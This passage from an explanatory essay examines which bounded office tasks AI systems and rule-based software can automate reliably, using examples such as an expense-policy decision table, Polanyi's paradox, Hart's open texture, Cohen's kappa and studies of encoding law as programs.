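# Which Bounded Cognitive Tasks Ready-Made AI Systems Automate Reliably, and What Makes a Task Definable by Rules

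## Bounded tasks, rules and ready-made AI systems

Automating knowledge work means giving software a task that a person used to do by reading, calculating, sorting or writing. Common examples are payroll, matching invoices with orders and sorting incoming mail. Some of these tasks run for years with almost no supervision, while others that seem no harder repeatedly need a person to step in. The difference is due partly to the software and partly to the task.

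A bounded task has a fixed start and end, and whoever does it has all the necessary information and authority at the outset. A ready-made, or off-the-shelf, system is software or an AI model that an organisation can buy and set up with instructions, settings and connections to its other programs, without training a new model.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work that turns given inputs into a stated output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Asking whether AI can do a whole job rarely gets a useful answer, because a job usually includes very different kinds of tasks.

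The United States had about 1.53 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. The entry of the same title in O*NET OnLine, the Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 30 tasks for these clerks. Many of the tasks have clear inputs and outputs. A clerk matching an order form with an invoice needs the two documents and either confirms that they match or notes what differs. A clerk computing tax deductions needs the pay figures and the tax tables and produces a number.

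The same entry also lists broader activities, including handling complaints and settling disputes. Suppose a supplier says it made a delivery that the warehouse says never arrived. The clerk may have to phone the driver, find out who signed, and ask a manager whether the supplier's goodwill is worth the money. Nobody can say at the start what information the clerk will need or when the dispute will be over, since the supplier may call again the next week.

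A single task entry can cover both bounded and unbounded work. In O*NET OnLine, for example, clerks "reconcile or note and report discrepancies". Spotting that two figures differ is bounded, but finding out why they differ may not be. Offices already divide the work at roughly this point. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, auditing clerks correct small errors themselves, such as transcription errors, and typically take major discrepancies to senior staff. An automated process similarly needs to pass the cases it cannot settle, called exceptions, to a person.

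In *The Foundations of Computational Management*, Jadad-Garcia and Jadad (2024) offer a procedure for breaking jobs into basic tasks. They define a basic task as one that a single worker or machine can complete independently, that consists of one action with one verb, and that has one identifiable outcome. "Draft the schedule for trade shows this year" is a basic task. They break a typical job-description line about coordinating or taking part in trade shows, which is not one, into 16 smaller pieces, such as booking the space and arranging travel. The procedure is useful, but a task described with a single verb can still be open-ended. One of the 16 pieces, overseeing adherence to the budget, continues for as long as there is a budget. They also let the worker consult other people during the task, and a worker who has to do so did not start with everything the task required.

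A job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says software has already automated many of the clerks' tasks, yet it projects that their number will fall by only 6% between 2025 and 2035. It expects the remaining clerks to do more analysis and advising. The projection could be badly wrong in either direction.

### Four kinds of system

Four kinds of system account for most automation of bounded tasks. For a buyer, they differ mainly in whether the user has to supply steps, examples or instructions.

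A fixed program follows steps that the user supplies in advance, including what to do with awkward cases. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by rate, looks up the tax band and subtracts the tax. A rules engine is a fixed program that stores its rules separately, as "if this condition holds, do that" statements, so that staff can change a spending limit without rewriting the software. It compares the facts of a case with the conditions and carries out whichever rules apply, and one rule's conclusion can trigger another. An invoice rule might approve payment if the quantity equals the quantity ordered and the price is within 1% of the agreed price, and otherwise hold the invoice for a clerk. The same input and rules always produce the same output.

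Robotic process automation (RPA) operates existing programs through their screens. A script clicks buttons, types into fields and copies what appears, in a fixed order that the user has programmed or recorded. It suits old systems that offer no direct connection. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built such a script for a Brazilian breast specialist who had been downloading patients' scan reports from a laboratory's website by hand. The script takes names from a spreadsheet, logs in, searches for each patient, picks out reports from 2024 and 2025 by date and keyword, saves them and marks the patient as done. Here too the user supplies the steps, and this task needed many. Titles on the site were unreliable, so the script also opens each document and looks for wording typical of surgical letters, which the doctor did not want. The site delivered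 files in several ways, so the script tries four methods of saving in turn. If the laboratory redesigns its pages, someone may have to reprogram the script.

A trained classifier puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, and its user supplies examples instead of steps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses one to turn written accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the part of the body and the event. Simple word-matching rules do badly at this because "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man" contain the same words, and because reports contain misspellings such as "lansaper" for landscaper (Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, 2024). So the Bureau gives a learning algorithm reports that people have already coded, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to match those codes as closely as it can. For each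 new report, the model produces a code and a measure of confidence. If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the Bureau keeps the human's code (Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, 2019). According to the Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), the classifier assigned between 72% and 89% of the codes in survey year 2023, depending on the type of code. In 2014 it had assigned 26% of the occupation codes and none of the others. These figures don't measure how many of the classifier's codes were correct. A classifier is ready-made only if somebody else has already trained it on the categories the buyer wants, and the Bureau had to train its own.

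A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. The user writes the request in ordinary language and supplies any documents the task needs. On its own, the model gives one answer to one request, such as finding the invoice number, date and total in an email. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes two larger arrangements. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps in advance and the model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model chooses its own steps and tools. It takes an action, such as opening a file or searching a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes or reaches a set limit. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents only for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, because agents cost more and their errors can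 compound. It also advises using the simplest arrangement that works, and this advice carries some weight because Anthropic sells language models.

Schulz and colleagues ran an agent on the same website as their script. Both went through the same 69 patients twice, a week apart.

| | RPA script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip a document | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Wanted reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
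| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Running cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The script beat the agent on every measure, but the trial favored it. The website's layout did not change during the trial, so the agent's ability to cope with a redesign, the main reason to use an agent, was not tested. The model was also small and is now old (Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite), and a current model might well miss fewer reports. It's less clear that a better model would close the gap in time and cost, because a script follows steps already written down and does not have to work out where the search box is for each patient.

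Andrej Karpathy, formerly director of AI at Tesla, made similar distinctions in a June 2025 talk. As Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) summarises it, people first made software by writing code, then by training neural networks, and now also by prompting language models in plain language. The newer methods have not replaced the older ones, and products combine them freely. Many established RPA and workflow platforms now include ready-made blocks that call a language-model agent, for instance to draft a reply to a customer or pass a message to the right member of staff, according to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). Schulz and colleagues also combined methods, letting their agent navigate the website itself but using fixed code for the date filter and for saving files. A product's label is therefore a poor guide, and a buyer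 has to check what the software will need for each step.

### What "reliably" adds to "can do"

If a system matches nine in ten invoices with the right orders, it can clearly do the task, but a firm can't tell from that figure alone whether the system can run unsupervised.

A system that processes a thousand invoices a month with 90% accuracy gets a hundred wrong. If all hundred come from one supplier who writes invoices by hand, the firm can send that supplier's invoices to a clerk and let the other nine hundred through unchecked. If the errors follow no pattern, a clerk has to check all thousand invoices to find them, and the firm may save very little. The average accuracy is the same in both cases. It also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. A misspelt reference number is a nuisance, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

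In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's average success rate from its reliability, which they define as how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs. They argue that if nobody can predict which tasks an agent will fail, a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but unacceptable for a system working unsupervised. When the agent is an assistant, a person checks its output before anyone acts on it.

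Consistency is easy to overlook in a short trial. All five of the reports that the agent of Schulz and colleagues missed were in the first round. A week later, with the same patients and the same website, it collected every one. A clinic that had tried it only in the second week would have concluded that it never misses a report. (The paper also gives both systems a 100% rate for patients with every expected report downloaded, which is hard to square with the five misses.)

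Software does not have to be perfect. Clerks also make mistakes, and firms employ auditing clerks partly to catch them. The useful comparison is between the whole process, including checks, with and without the software.

### Can it, does it pay, and should it?

People often confuse three questions about automating a task: whether a system can do it reliably, whether using the system costs less than it brings in, and whether it is right to use it. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a review of the models economists use to study automation, describes automation as enabling capital (machines and software) to perform tasks that previously fell to labour. This description covers who or what does the work, but leaves open whether the change is cheap or good.

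A task can be easy to automate but not worth automating. The Brazilian agent cost 18.7 cents per report, and the script cost 3 cents. At the American clerk's median wage of $24.36 an hour, those amounts would pay for about 28 seconds and less than five seconds of a clerk's time, respectively. These running costs are low, but they exclude building the system, repairing it and checking its output. With only 69 patients on the list, the programming could easily cost more than the manual work did.

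A firm should sometimes hesitate to automate a task even when a system can do it accurately and at a low enough cost. A short program could send every debt to a collection agency on its sixtieth day overdue. It would work and would probably save money, but that doesn't settle whether someone ought to look at the debtor's circumstances first. Profitable automation can also be undesirable for a whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, an economic analysis, raises the possibility that firms are automating at an excessive rate.

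A single score tends to hide these distinctions. Jadad-Garcia and Jadad rate a task from 0 to 4 on each of five conditions: standardised input, well-defined rules, repetition, available data and a verifiable output. They add up the points and call a task highly suitable for automation if it scores 16 to 20. But repetition mostly affects whether automation is worth the cost. A payroll program calculates the first payslip as accurately as the thousandth, although a classifier does need past cases to learn from. Adding up the points is a worse problem, because a task with full marks on four conditions and zero on the fifth still scores 16, even if the zero means that nobody can verify the output.

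It is safer to apply the tests one at a time. The first is whether anyone can write down the right action for every case in scope, so that different people, or a program, would reach the same result. Such a task is rule-definable, and labour economists call it routine, even if it is interesting to do. If nobody can write the steps down, the second test is whether someone can easily judge a finished result right or wrong, which makes the task checkable. The third is whether the inputs, the outputs and the authority to act all lie inside the task. The next steps are to look at what organisations have automated, first with fixed rules and then with AI models, and to measure whether a given system is reliable enough to run alone. Cost comes after reliability because the price of a system depends on how much checking it needs. The last question is whether the task should be automated, which good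 results on the earlier tests do not settle.

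## Can the steps be written down as rules?

People can write down every step of a payroll calculation in advance, but they do a lot of other office work without being able to list the steps. For more than twenty years, economists have used this difference to predict which work computers will take over.

### Routine tasks and Polanyi's paradox

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if machines can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards that, like a modern program, fixed each step in advance. The definition fitted the American data well. Between the 1970s and 1998, workers shifted from routine work to other kinds, most of all in the industries that computerised fastest. In the 1960s, before most offices had computers, the same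 industries showed almost no such shift.

To explain why some tasks fall outside the definition, Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A good driver, for example, can't write instructions that would make a beginner drive well. Such knowledge is called tacit. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) uses the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the resulting obstacle, which is that engineers can't program a computer to imitate a process that nobody explicitly understands. Autor's examples, none of them difficult for people who have the skill, include cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognising a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

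The 2003 paper gives two examples of tasks that are easy for most adults but not routine: driving through city traffic and deciphering the scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque. Machines now do both. Banks' software reads the amount from a cheque that a customer has photographed with a phone, and Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. The cheque example was already doubtful in 2003, because Yann LeCun and colleagues had reported in 1998 that banks were using their neural network to read several million cheques a day.

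Engineers trained a program to read handwriting from a great many examples, without writing down what makes a scrawl a 7. By the 2003 definition, reading a scrawled cheque is therefore still non-routine, even though machines can do it. The definition remains a good test of whether people can state the rules, but it no longer marks the limit of what machines can do. Autor and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they wrote that explicit instructions were a binding constraint "at present", and a footnote mentions neural networks as a technology under development.

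A written rule is useful because people can read it, argue about it and apply it with the same result, which nobody can do with the few million numbers in a trained network. Even if a trained network counts as a program, calling its task routine for that reason would make everything a computer does routine by definition, and the word would no longer distinguish some computer tasks from others.

Another way past Polanyi's paradox is to change the task. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to verify a signature. They also cite AI pioneer Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. For example, an office that replaces its handwritten forms with a web page of drop-down lists no longer needs a person or machine to read handwriting.

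Written rules are worth trying first, even though learning systems can work without them. They are cheap and consistent, and an employee whose expense claim is rejected can find out which rule it broke.

### An expense policy as a decision table

The simplest way to find out whether a task is rule-definable is to try to write the rules. Suppose a firm has this policy:

*Staff on business trips may claim up to $60 a day for meals. Claims must include receipts. The firm rejects claims made more than 30 days after the trip. A manager decides on claims above the limit.*

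A decision table tests whether a rule that most people would call clear really is clear. Each column holds a condition, and each row gives a combination of answers and the action that follows.

| Rule | Made within 30 days? | Receipts included? | $60 a day or less? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pay |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Send to manager |
| 3 | Yes | No | Either | Return to employee |
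| 4 | No | Either | Either | Reject |

A rule-definable task has to meet five conditions, and the attempt to draw the table tests each of them.

**Every case has a rule.** Three yes-or-no questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of answers. Rules 1 and 2 cover one each, rule 3 covers two and rule 4 covers four, so the table is complete. The policy it was based on had a gap, because it requires receipts but doesn't specify what happens to a claim without them. Whoever drew the table chose "Return to employee", and another person might have chosen "Reject". Someone with authority over the policy ought to make that choice, but in practice a programmer often makes it and may not notice.

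**No two rules conflict.** Under the policy, the firm rejects late claims and a manager decides on large ones, so the rules conflict when a claim is both late and large. In the table, the lateness rule takes priority, so the firm rejects the claim.

A person can spot such a clash by eye when there are three conditions, but twenty conditions give more than a million combinations, so the search needs software. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), a study of financial regulation, turns the provisions of a statute into logical constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that looks for a set of facts satisfying all of them at once. If none exists, the encoded provisions contradict each other. But this test is too weak for a decision table. The expense policy would pass it, because an ordinary claim, on time and under the limit, satisfies every sentence. A better test is to have the solver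 look for any possible claim that triggers two rules with different actions.

**The input shows the value of every term.** A receipt clearly shows the date, but it doesn't show whether the employee was on a business trip. A receipt for dinner in Chicago looks the same whether the diner was there for a client or a cousin's wedding. A single receipt also doesn't show whether the employee went over a daily limit, because it leaves out the day's other meals. The firm can fix both problems by requiring a trip number and giving the software all the claims for the same trip.

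**The rules list their exceptions.** A higher limit of $90 in certain expensive cities only adds a column to the table, provided the policy names the cities. Exceptions that nobody listed cause problems. For example, an employee might fall ill on the last day of a trip, spend five weeks in hospital and then file a claim. Nearly everyone at the firm would want to pay it, but rule 4 rejects it. The firm could add a row that sends unusual claims to a person, but it would then have to define "unusual".

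A row that sends claims to a person also makes the first condition trivial to meet. A table with the single rule "send everything to the manager" is complete and free of conflict, but it automates almost nothing. The share of claims that reach "Pay" or "Reject" without a person's judgement is a better measure of how much of the task the rules automate.

**The rules stay the same, or change in a stated way.** Suppose the limit rises to $70 on January 1, and an employee files a claim on January 10 for a dinner on December 20. The firm has to say whether the date of the meal or the date of the claim decides the limit, and the software has to keep both the old table and the new one. If the policy changes every few weeks, people may be able to define the task at any given moment but never have an up-to-date table.

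### "Reasonable" and the vehicles in the park

Many real policies have one more sentence: *The firm also pays other reasonable travel costs.* It can be added to the table as a new column headed "Reasonable?", with "Pay" for yes and "Reject" for no. A solver would find no gap or conflict, but nobody can fill in the column from the claim. Someone has to judge whether $140 is reasonable for a taxi at one in the morning, when the trains have stopped, or whether $45 is reasonable for laundry on the ninth day of a trip that was supposed to last four.

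The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of this problem, first in a 1958 essay and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. General words have a core of settled cases surrounded by doubtful ones. Hart called this open texture, a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

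Hart thought the doubtful cases would arise even with careful drafting, because people who write a rule can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. When the first electric scooter arrives at the park gate, someone has to make a new decision between quiet paths and easy travel, which even a close reading of the word "vehicle" can't settle.

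Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, thought Hart had conceded too little, because even seemingly settled cases depend on what a rule is for. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is hard to believe the rule against vehicles was meant to exclude it. Fuller may well be right, but such cases are rare. A firm can automate the ordinary cases and accept that the system will sometimes get an unusual one wrong, provided somebody can correct the mistake afterwards.

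Terms also differ in how much open texture they have. The figure "$60" has hardly any. "Receipt" has some, because a clerk may wonder whether a card statement counts, and "reasonable" is almost entirely open to interpretation.

Lawyers say that a drafter chooses between rules and standards. A limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions is a standard. In a 1992 article, the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. With a rule, this happens before people act, and with a standard, it happens afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit situations that come up often. A firm with 5,000 hotel claims a year should probably set a price limit, but it would be wasting its time writing a detailed rule for evacuating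 staff from a hurricane.

The firm might replace "a reasonable hotel" with "a hotel costing up to $220 a night". Two clerks and a program would then reach the same result, but the change would alter the policy as well as clarify it. The firm would refuse a $230 room during a trade fair when every cheaper room in the city is taken, and pay $219 for a room in a town where a good one costs $90. Automating the task with a fixed limit means accepting such errors. Whether a rule that runs correctly is also fair is a separate question. As a compromise, the firm could pay claims up to $220 automatically and have a person apply the original "reasonable" standard only to higher ones.

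A standard can also drift while the people applying it believe they are doing the same thing as before. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) gives an example from German hospitals, which need a minimum number of cases a year to be entitled to perform certain procedures. A hospital that falls short may still keep its entitlement, depending on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of sites below the threshold that were nonetheless entitled rose from 34% to 64%. No fixed program could have reproduced these judgements about doubt, although one could have applied the threshold each year.

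### Do two people reach the same result?

A rule-definable task should give the same result whoever does it. A simple test is to have two clerks separately apply the written policy to the same 100 claims, then compare their results.

Suppose the two clerks approve the same 80 claims and reject the same 12. Of the other eight, only the first clerk approves four, and only the second approves the remaining four. They agree on 92 of the 100 claims, so their agreement is 0.92.

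Some of that agreement would have occurred even if neither clerk had read anything. Each of them approves 84 claims and rejects 16. Two people who approved 84% of claims at random would both approve 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.7056 of them, and would both reject 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256. By luck alone they would agree on about 0.731 of the claims. Cohen's kappa takes this chance agreement out by dividing the agreement the clerks achieved beyond luck by the most they could have achieved:

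kappa = (0.92 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The correction for chance agreement can be large when nearly all the answers are the same. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that two coders sorting incidents agreed 91% of the time on a first screening question and 80% of the time on a different question, yet kappa was almost the same for both, at 0.47 and 0.46. The raw percentages alone would have made the first question seem much clearer.

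A kappa of 0.70, which many researchers would accept, means for the firm that eight claims in every hundred get an answer that depends on which clerk opened them. Reading those eight is the most useful next step. If the clerks disagreed over the word "reasonable" in seven of them, the firm knows which sentence to rewrite. If they misread some dates, the policy may be fine.

Sometimes there is no obvious way to fix an instruction. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a study of AI companions' descriptions of themselves, two coders had to decide whether a new remark added anything to a store of earlier ones. Using identical instructions, they agreed on 58 pairs out of 100. The study concludes that "adds something" was not a stable yes-or-no property under that instruction. An automated judge was also inconsistent, marking 5.8% of 398 pairs as redundant when given the instruction in Japanese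 and 0.3% when given an English version. A different wording might have helped, but the study did not test one.

High agreement is harder to interpret than low agreement, because people can agree without being able to state the rule they follow. Two clerks would agree almost perfectly on which digits on a pile of cheques are 7s, although neither could write down how to recognise one. Clerks who have shared an office for ten years may agree about reasonable taxi fares because they have the same habits, not because the written policy is clear. To test the policy itself, the firm should include people who know only the policy, such as new staff. If only the veterans agree, part of the rule is unwritten, and a programmer working from the document won't find it.

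Kappa also can't detect an error that both people make. Suppose the policy excludes alcohol, but neither clerk reads the lines on a restaurant bill. They will agree on every dinner and reimburse the wine each time. Only an outside check, such as an audit, would reveal the mistake. The test also doesn't cover situations missing from the sample, and a hundred ordinary claims probably won't include one from an employee who has just left hospital.

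### Law as a program

Legislation is a harder test than an expense policy, and people have been trying to turn it into software for decades. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of a 1981 law defining British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language built on logic. A Prolog rule has the form "A if B and C". To establish A, the program tries to establish B and then C, looking for further rules or facts and asking the user when it finds none. Simplified, the first rule was that a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, to a parent who was a citizen or had settled there.

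Sergot and colleagues managed to translate most of the British Nationality Act into rules a program could apply. The Act rests largely on facts such as dates and places of birth, and they found less ambiguity than they had expected. It was a favourable case, because it was fairly self-contained and no court decisions had yet complicated it when they began in 1983. They also tested the program on only a limited number of real and invented people, so their work is stronger evidence that such a law can be written as code than that their code was correct.

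The program did not define the Act's vague terms, such as "good character". It could assume that such a condition held and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". As with the "Reasonable?" column, the logic around the term runs automatically, but a person still has to judge whether the condition is met.

Other problems came from parts of the Act that looked precise. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats whatever it can't prove as false. This is convenient for handling exceptions, because the general rule then applies to anyone who can't be shown to fall under one. But if a foundling's parents are both unknown, a simple version of the program can't prove that either qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and denies citizenship to a child whom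 the Act protects. Sergot and colleagues rewrote the rule so that the question of whether either parent qualified arose only after both had been identified, and the user then had to answer it.

In the same clause, they found a case that the drafters seem not to have anticipated. If a foundling's parents turned up later and neither qualified, the child would have to lose a citizenship already acquired, and the Act had no provision for that. They also had to decide for themselves when a foundling becomes a citizen, and chose the date of discovery as a workable approximation.

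Later sections repeatedly required changes to earlier code. One section says that a man is the father only of his legitimate children. Another lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. "X is a parent of Y" therefore had to become "X is a parent of Y on a certain date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change. A programmer who had encoded only the first few sections would have had no reason to expect this.

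Tax law written as code has gone further into practical use. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language designed for the French tax code, as following the law "section by section, clause by clause" so that lawyers can compare the two. Bae reports that Mlang, the compiler from the same project, passed all 476 usable cases in the French tax administration's private tests for 2018. Tax law is easier to write as rules than "reasonable travel costs" because most of its terms are amounts of money and an official body already publishes much of the detail.

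### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit seems even easier to write as a rule, because enforcing it means comparing one number with another. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment, reported in 2013, in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate this task, each without consulting the others. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. They had two weeks, a recording of a Toyota Prius's speed during a commute of about an hour, and a table of the speed limits along the way, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some had to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent. Some worked from a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

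The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023) reports 498 tickets for the group enforcing the letter of the law and one for the group enforcing its intent, on the same 66-minute drive. The driver seldom broke the limit and never by more than ten miles per hour.

The contrast between 498 and one is partly because the researchers gave the two groups different instructions. But the law also leaves questions open. It sets a speed limit but does not specify how to count offences. If a car stays above the limit for two minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, has the driver committed one offence or 120? A police officer with a speed gun never had to decide, because the officer stopped the car. The law also does not specify how much tolerance to allow. With its cruise control set exactly to the limit,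 the car sometimes drifted over it on hills, and most officers would let that go.

Expense policies have the same gap. If two colleagues split a $110 dinner into two receipts of $55, both receipts qualify for payment under rule 1 of the table. A clerk who saw the receipts together might well treat them as one dinner.

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), by the same four researchers, observes that an algorithm needs every decision about context made in advance, whereas an officer can make such decisions on the spot. Merigoux's *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* (2022) says the programmer must make sure that the program captures both the letter and the intent of the law. The students had no legal training and no authority to decide what the law's letter or intent required. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), they said they would not want to drive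 under the programs they had written, though one would have agreed if she could build in an exception for herself.

Speed limits can be encoded. Speed cameras issue tickets every day because somebody with authority has decided on the tolerance and on what counts as one offence. The experiment shows that many such decisions remain even when the text contains a number, and that people make them very differently without guidance. Shay and colleagues therefore recommended a written specification and rigorous testing.

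### Language models as rule writers

Language models can now do the programmers' part in minutes. A program generated from the expense policy may run without errors, but writing it requires the same choices the students had to make, and those choices are usually not listed with the code.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, ran a version of the two-clerk test on nine leading models. They used ten provisions of EU law from data protection, consumer law, AI regulation and similar fields. Each model turned the provisions into trees of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Another model matched up the concepts in the trees, and a solver searched each pair of trees for every combination of facts on which they gave different answers. This is more thorough than comparing clerks on a sample of claims, because the solver also finds cases that nobody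 has encountered. A model turned some of the cases the solver found into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

Trees that looked similar still disagreed on many cases. On Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists forbidden uses of AI, the models split about evenly on whether police may use a system that sorts people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree on this, so better programming would not have settled it. However, Vernie and Grabmair deliberately picked complicated provisions, and an expense policy should cause fewer disagreements. Their method also relies on a model to match the concepts correctly, and they had no way to measure how often it did.

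Human experts are not obviously more consistent. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Even after they had agreed on a common set of terms, only 10% to 30% of their rules matched fully, and 26% to 53% matched in meaning. These figures may exaggerate the practical disagreement, because they compare the rules rather than the resulting decisions, and differently written sets of rules can still produce the same decision in every case.

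A gap in the text is more dangerous than a disputed word when a model writes the rules. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested whether models could identify when a legal text leaves a conclusion open. The models often labeled a conclusion as following from the text when it didn't, apparently by relying on unstated assumptions. A formal solver given a logical translation of the text more often reported that it had too little information. Someone drawing the expense table by hand has to stop and think about the claim without receipts, but a model may just fill in "Reject", and nobody will know that the policy doesn't cover that case.

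All these studies compare one reading with another, so, like kappa, they can't show whether either reading is correct. Bae instead checked encoded law against records of what happened. Under Korean law, small and medium-sized firms enjoy certain benefits, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae wrote the legal test as a program by hand and compared its answers with 10,901 such statements from 1,677 companies. The program agreed with the statements 89.1% of the time. When a company's revenue was within 20% of a ceiling, where small differences matter most, agreement was 76.8%.

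The date of the law mattered a good deal, mostly because of a transitional provision outside the main text. This 2014 provision let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 31, 2018. A program that ignored it matched only 83% to 86% of the statements for 2015 to 2017. Adding the provision and a rule that firms may use a grace period only once raised this to between 89% and 90%. One sentence of the provision has two plausible readings, and Bae found no official ruling on the point. The companies' statements fitted Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings give different results. This is evidence of how companies apply the law, but it doesn't prove what the law means, because companies can share a mistake.

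Four language models also wrote programs for the Korean rule, from different selections of the legal text. In the comparison Bae had planned in advance, no method of selecting the text did better across all four models. For three of them, Bae's own method had a clear lead when the programs were graded against Bae's reading of the law, and a smaller lead when they were graded against the companies' statements. Bae notes that the lead shrank partly because of how the comparison works. Still, anyone who grades a program by their own understanding of the rules is partly measuring whether the program matches that understanding.

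A firm can use this method with little effort by running its decision table over last year's expense claims and reading the ones where the table and the clerks disagree. Some of these disagreements will be clerks' errors. In Bae's case, most of the mismatches seemed to come more from missing facts than from misread law. In a sample of 60, about 32% appeared to involve ownership requirements that the program left out, and another 27% grace periods that firms had used before the data began.

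## Can the result be checked when the steps cannot be written down?

A postal worker can read a scrawled address without being able to explain how, which is another example of Polanyi's paradox. But anyone who looks at the envelope can tell whether the worker read it correctly, so engineers need only a large set of images and the correct address for each to teach a machine to do the same.

According to the U.S. Postal Service's *Postal Facts*, its machines read nearly 98% of hand-addressed letters. People deal with the rest. At Utah's distribution center, people must handle about 75,000 of the three million letters that arrive each day, according to Postal Times' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*. These figures treat a letter as read whenever a machine produces an address, and some of those addresses will be wrong.

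According to Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's *What can machine learning do?* (2017), machine learning needs a fully specified task, a measure of performance, and experience to learn from, usually pairs of inputs and correct outputs. The model's accuracy depends heavily on where those outputs come from. A model that learns to spot skin cancer from doctors' diagnoses will copy the doctors' mistakes, but one that learns from the results of later biopsies can become more accurate than the doctors.

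### Eight criteria from 2017

Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Mitchell, a computer scientist, also listed eight criteria for tasks that suited machine learning at the time. Some apply much better today than others.

| Criterion in 2017 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Weakened for inputs, still binds for outputs |
| Large digital sets of examples | Much weakened |
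| Clear feedback, goals and measures | Still binds |
| No long reasoning that needs background knowledge | Much weakened |
| No need to explain the decision in detail | Partly weakened |
| Tolerance for error | Still binds |
| A phenomenon that changes slowly | Still binds |
| No physical skill | Still binds, but rarely matters for office work |

A buyer no longer has to collect thousands of examples of each task. In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI gave legal research questions to three legal products and to ChatGPT. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%, as Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports. At least one big vendor took part but kept its results private, so the range may overstate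 how well legal products perform. ChatGPT's score is better evidence, because it is a general product that learned from an enormous amount of text, none of which its users had to supply.

**Long reasoning.** Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes two software projects that would each take a person three to 30 years. AI agents working almost alone completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. The code was of low quality, but producing it required long chains of dependent decisions. Models' reasoning improved partly through practice on problems with checkable answers. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that models trained this way learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations.

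A language model will explain any decision on request. This helps, but a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a firm that owes people the real reason for a decision is still better off with written rules.

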